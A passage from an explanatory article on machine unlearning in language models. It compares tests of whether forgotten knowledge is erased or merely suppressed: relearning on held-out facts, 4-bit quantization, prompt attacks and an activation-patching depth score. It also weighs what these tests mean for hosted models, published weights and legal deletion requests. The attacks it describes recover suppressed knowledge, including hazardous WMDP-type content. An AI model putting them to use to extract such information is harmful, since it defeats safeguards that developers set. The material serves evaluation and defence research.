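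The choice of text matters too. Lists of English women's names brought the pair back 20 percent of the time, and gibberish 9 percent. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the text relates to the forgotten material. Yoon and colleagues argue that shared sentence structure matters more. If so, a tester could choose text on the right subject and still fail to recover the fact because the phrasing differs.

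Some studies train on the forget set itself. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO or training to answer "I don't know" quickly regained the TOFU answers this way. Models unlearned with its own method regained them more slowly, but still faster than a retrained model. In *BLADE* (2026), one pass over the forget set undid some of the unlearning for both methods compared, including its own. But the forget set would teach the answers to any model, even one that had never known them, so relearning suggests leftover knowledge only if it is faster than a retrained model's. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) therefore adopts a rule from earlier work on image models that the unlearned model should do no better than the retrained one after the same further training.

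### Testing on facts the attacker has not seen

Deeb and Roger's test avoids reteaching the answers. They start from a strict definition. Take a question such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If unlearning has removed the answer from the weights, the weights should look the same whichever year is correct. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the original weights and $U$ for the unlearning method, the mutual information must be zero:

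$$I(U(\theta);Y)=0$$

No one can calculate how much information remains in a real model after unlearning, so researchers estimate it with an attack. They split a set of unrelated facts into five parts, make the model unlearn all of them, then train it on four parts and test it on the fifth. Learning the date of one event shouldn't help the model with the date of another, so if it also recovers the fifth part, it must have held those facts all along, and the training has removed whatever was hiding them.

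They tried this on Llama 3 8B with gradient ascent plus a retain term, RMU, and training on wrong answers. Three of their datasets covered knowledge from the model's original training: the years of historical events, general knowledge, and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. The unlearned models reached at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original model had after the same further training. That ratio slightly overstates how much knowledge remained, because the questions were multiple-choice. If the original model scored 60 percent on questions with four options, for example, a model with no knowledge would reach 42 percent of that score by guessing.

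The results were very different on a fourth dataset, for which Deeb and Roger made up names and birth years and taught them to the model by fine-tuning before unlearning them. After gradient ascent or training on wrong answers, the attack recovered less than 35 percent of the original accuracy. A model that had never seen the birth years reached 31.2 percent at best after the same training, so these two methods seem to have come close to erasing the information. RMU did not, because the attack recovered most of the birth years.

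This difference matters for the keyword attack because News, Books and TOFU also use facts taught by fine-tuning. Such facts may be easier to erase than knowledge from the original training, so success on these benchmarks might not carry over to the biological knowledge or personal data that people most want to remove. But Deeb and Roger tested only one dataset of fine-tuned facts, and the quantization results suggest that unlearned models still held much of News and Books.

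They also checked whether their test could find facts they knew were hidden. They taught birthdays to the first half of a model's layers, then trained only the second half to conceal some of them, which left the stored facts untouched. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35 percent, and the attack brought it back to 83 percent. But they warn that the attack could miss facts that a model hides one at a time in different places, because revealing some would not help recover the others.

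*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) repeated the retraining test on the historical dates and WMDP. A model that has forgotten less has less to regain, so its accuracy may rise less for that reason alone. To correct for this, the study compared models with nearly the same accuracy before the attack. Models with the paper's own method added were still less accurate after retraining, which suggests that robustness to retraining can improve even when ordinary questions show no difference.

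### The Unlearning Depth Score

All the tests so far require changing the prompt or the model. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) instead measures how much of the answer remains in the unlearned model's hidden states. Its Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) patches those states into the original model and uses a retrained model for calibration. Hong and colleagues had patched states from the original model into the unlearned one, which risks copying the answer into the model being tested.

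First, all three models read the same question and correct answer. At the positions from which the original model predicts the answer's key tokens, its hidden state in one layer is replaced with the retrained model's. The original model then finishes its calculation, and the drop in the answer's log-probability shows how much that layer's state was contributing. The second stage repeats this with states from the unlearned model. For a source model $M$ and a layer $l$, the drop is

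$$\Delta_l(M)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\log p(y_t)-\log p_{M\to l}(y_t)\right]$$

where $p$ is the original model's probability and $p_{M\to l}$ its probability after the replacement. If the unlearned model's state does as much damage as the retrained model's, it carries no more of the answer. If it does none, the answer is still there. The score combines the layers:

$$\mathrm{UDS}=\frac{\sum_{l\in K}\Delta_l(\text{ret})\cdot\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\Delta_l(\text{unl})}{\Delta_l(\text{ret})},\,0,\,1\right)}{\sum_{l\in K}\Delta_l(\text{ret})}$$

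Here "ret" and "unl" are the retrained and unlearned models, "clip" limits the ratio to between 0 and 1, and $K$ contains the layers where the retrained model's state causes a drop of more than 0.05. A score of 0 means the knowledge is intact, and a score of 1 means it is as absent as in the retrained model. The score for the whole model is the average over the questions.

Lee, Kim and Jo illustrate this with a model trained to prefer "I don't know" to the answer "historical fiction". These are its figures for every other layer from the seventh on:

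| Layer | Drop with the retrained model's state | Drop with the unlearned model's state | Share erased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.053 | −0.059 | 0.00 |
| 9 | 0.346 | 0.039 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 0.838 | 0.088 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 1.299 | 0.299 | 0.23 |
| 15 | 1.713 | 0.436 | 0.25 |

At layer 15, the retrained model's state makes each answer token about 5.5 times less likely on average, while the unlearned model's state makes it only about 1.5 times less likely. Across all the layers included in the score, the result is 0.209, so most of the answer is still there. Another technique, which converts each layer's state directly into word predictions, gave 0.801 for the same example. Unlearning apparently changed how the model represented the answer, but the original model's later layers could still use it.

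To validate UDS, Lee, Kim and Jo trained 30 models with the forget set and 30 without it. UDS separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.971, meaning that a random model trained without the forget set scores higher than a random one trained with it about 97 percent of the time. The best output-only measure reached 0.947. A threshold of 0.77 separated the groups best, and the researchers suggest using it to decide whether the information was erased. UDS also changed little when they rounded a model to 4 bits or trained it for one pass on the forget set.

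They then scored eight unlearning methods, using the settings that did best on a combination of forgetting, privacy and usefulness that left out UDS:

| Method | What it trains the model to do | UDS |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | Match its own predictions with the forgotten tokens scored lower | 0.871 |
| AltPO | Prefer plausible alternative answers | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | Avoid the answer, as in a simpler form of NPO | 0.739 |
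| IdkDPO | Prefer "I don't know" to the answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | Send hidden states in a random direction | 0.667 |
| NPO | Avoid the answer | 0.619 |
| GradDiff | Gradient ascent with the ordinary loss on the retain set | 0.515 |
| IdkNLL | Answer "I don't know" | 0.251 |

Only UNDIAL and AltPO pass the 0.77 boundary, and UNDIAL did very badly on separate tests of whether an outsider could tell that the model had trained on the forget set. Most of the others score well below 0.77 but well above 0, so whether a method erases or suppresses knowledge may be a matter of degree. Scores also depend on a method's settings. When UDS was used in selecting models, the chosen NPO model had a higher learning rate and scored 0.199 higher, which would put it at about 0.82.

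An average near one half could mean that a model lost about half of its information on every fact, or that it lost all of it on half the facts. Lee, Kim and Jo scored a model that had never seen half of the forget set and had fully learned the rest. It got 0.496, nearly the same as GradDiff. Scores for individual questions help distinguish these cases. In one IdkNLL model, yes-or-no questions averaged 0.624 and questions about people's names averaged 0.025, so someone worried about names would learn little from the overall score of 0.076.

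UDS also relies on hidden states from one particular question, which is a weakness if unlearning only reduces attention to key words. If the unlearned model no longer used "Beats Music" in that question, it might never retrieve "Apple", and its hidden states would carry no trace of the answer. UDS would then be high even though the fact was still in the weights and a better prompt could retrieve it. The 60 validation models had either learned the facts or never seen them, so the validation didn't test whether UDS detects a fact that a model learned but can no longer look up. A low UDS is therefore good evidence that a model still holds a fact, but a high UDS is weaker evidence that the fact is gone.

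The evidence also comes only from TOFU, and mostly from a one-billion-parameter Llama model, so there is no reason to expect the 0.77 boundary to hold elsewhere. The scale from 0 to 1 requires a retrained model. Without one, a tester can still run the second stage and rank unlearned models in almost the same order (rank correlation 0.994), but can't tell whether the best one has erased enough.

### How far to trust the retrained model

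A retrained model is a useful control only if it lacks the information. In *Suppression or Deletion*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) made image classifiers forget a class such as birds, then restored the original classifier's internal features for that class, amplifying the change tenfold. Most unlearned classifiers recognised birds again, but so did the one retrained without bird pictures, with up to 99.6 percent accuracy. The retrained classifier had started from a network already trained on a huge collection of images, so it may still have contained information about birds. The amplified features may also have supplied the answer themselves. Either way, recovery in that test can't show that an unlearning method failed.

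Retraining results vary from run to run. Yang and Yeung taught made-up facts to small language models and built several retrained models from independent runs. The loss on a fact could differ by 0.93 between two runs, a factor of about 2.5 in probability. They had planned to certify an unlearned model if it met fixed limits for forgetting and damage, but the retrained model met all of them in only 1 of 45 cases. They therefore replaced the limits with ones based on how much retrained models vary.

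Even a close match to the retrained model can be misleading if the comparison uses the same wording as the training. Yang and Yeung found that models which looked adequate by this standard still gave the forgotten facts far too much probability when the wording was new. The models' loss on these facts was 2.82 lower than on facts they had never learned, or about 17 times the probability. Tests of unlearning therefore need questions that neither the original training nor the unlearning used.

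### A hosted model

The importance of leftover knowledge depends on what people can do with the model. If outsiders can only send prompts to a company's servers, the company needs to control the model's output. Ren and colleagues argue that suppression may be enough for many commercial uses, provided the model doesn't reproduce the material under the conditions the company expects. Deeb and Roger, who favour removal, also accept that safety may only require making information hard enough to reach.

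Suppression can block some outputs that erasure would still allow. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that a retrained model can still produce what someone wanted to remove. Their example is an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures, which could draw Mickey Mouse because people had taken photographs at Disney parks. A model might also work out dangerous chemistry from harmless textbooks, or use information that a user puts in the prompt. Retraining without a few documents wouldn't prevent this, but a filter on the model's answers might.

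For a hosted model, a prompt attack directly tests the company's concern, as long as the tester has no more access than an outsider. A recovery that required the original model's key tokens is weaker evidence of that risk. A failed attack is only mildly reassuring, because thousands of users will try more prompts than any tester. When someone finds a leak, the company can add a filter or update the model. If it also sells fine-tuning, its customers may be able to run the kind of training that Hu and colleagues used, and the results for prompts alone no longer describe the risk.

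### Published weights

Once a developer publishes the weights, suppression is much harder to defend. Bogen and colleagues note that such a model can't carry a filter with it, so whoever runs the model decides whether to add one. Users can fine-tune it on whatever they like. They may also undo the unlearning by accident when they round the weights to 4 bits, as many people do to run a model on a small computer. The developer can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

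Tests that change the weights are therefore realistic attacks here, and a developer who has run only prompt attacks has skipped the easiest ways to recover the information. The results of these tests are best compared with what the same attacker could do starting from a retrained model. If recovering the forgotten knowledge takes as much data and computing as teaching it from nothing, whatever remains in the weights gives the attacker no advantage. Deeb and Roger's results suggest that common unlearning methods fell far short of this standard for knowledge from a model's original training.

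Some methods also leave the original weights in place. Ren and colleagues observe that low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers often train instead of the model's own, can't erase anything from the underlying model. If the developer publishes such an adapter separately, a user can run the model without it.

### A legal deletion request

A person who asks a company to delete their data may object to its use in training, whether or not the model repeats it. Bogen and colleagues stress that lawyers still debate how the right to erasure, Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, applies to a trained model. If a law requires a company to remove the data from its training set, suppressing the output probably wouldn't comply. Retraining the model without the data would, even if the new model could still guess the person's phone number from general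 patterns.

A prompt attack is poor evidence of whether a person's data was erased on request. If the model gives the right phone number, it may have learned the number from another page or guessed it. If it doesn't, the person's data may still have influenced the weights. Tests for whether a particular text was in the training data address the request more directly, though Deeb and Roger rightly reject them for judging misuse, because there it doesn't matter which document a dangerous fact came from.

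Suppression also has some legal support. In 2019, the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that Google had to remove certain links from search results in EU countries, but not necessarily delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues think courts might judge suppression in AI models by whether the developer made a reasonable effort, and might look at how hard the information is to extract afterwards. A prompt attack would then be relevant evidence, and a court would have to decide how much effort by an attacker the developer should have to guard against. A judge might well consider the suppression adequate if recovering an answer required computing key tokens on the original model and trying dozens of prompts. Suppression would be harder to defend if the answer came back when a customer installed the 4-bit version of the model.
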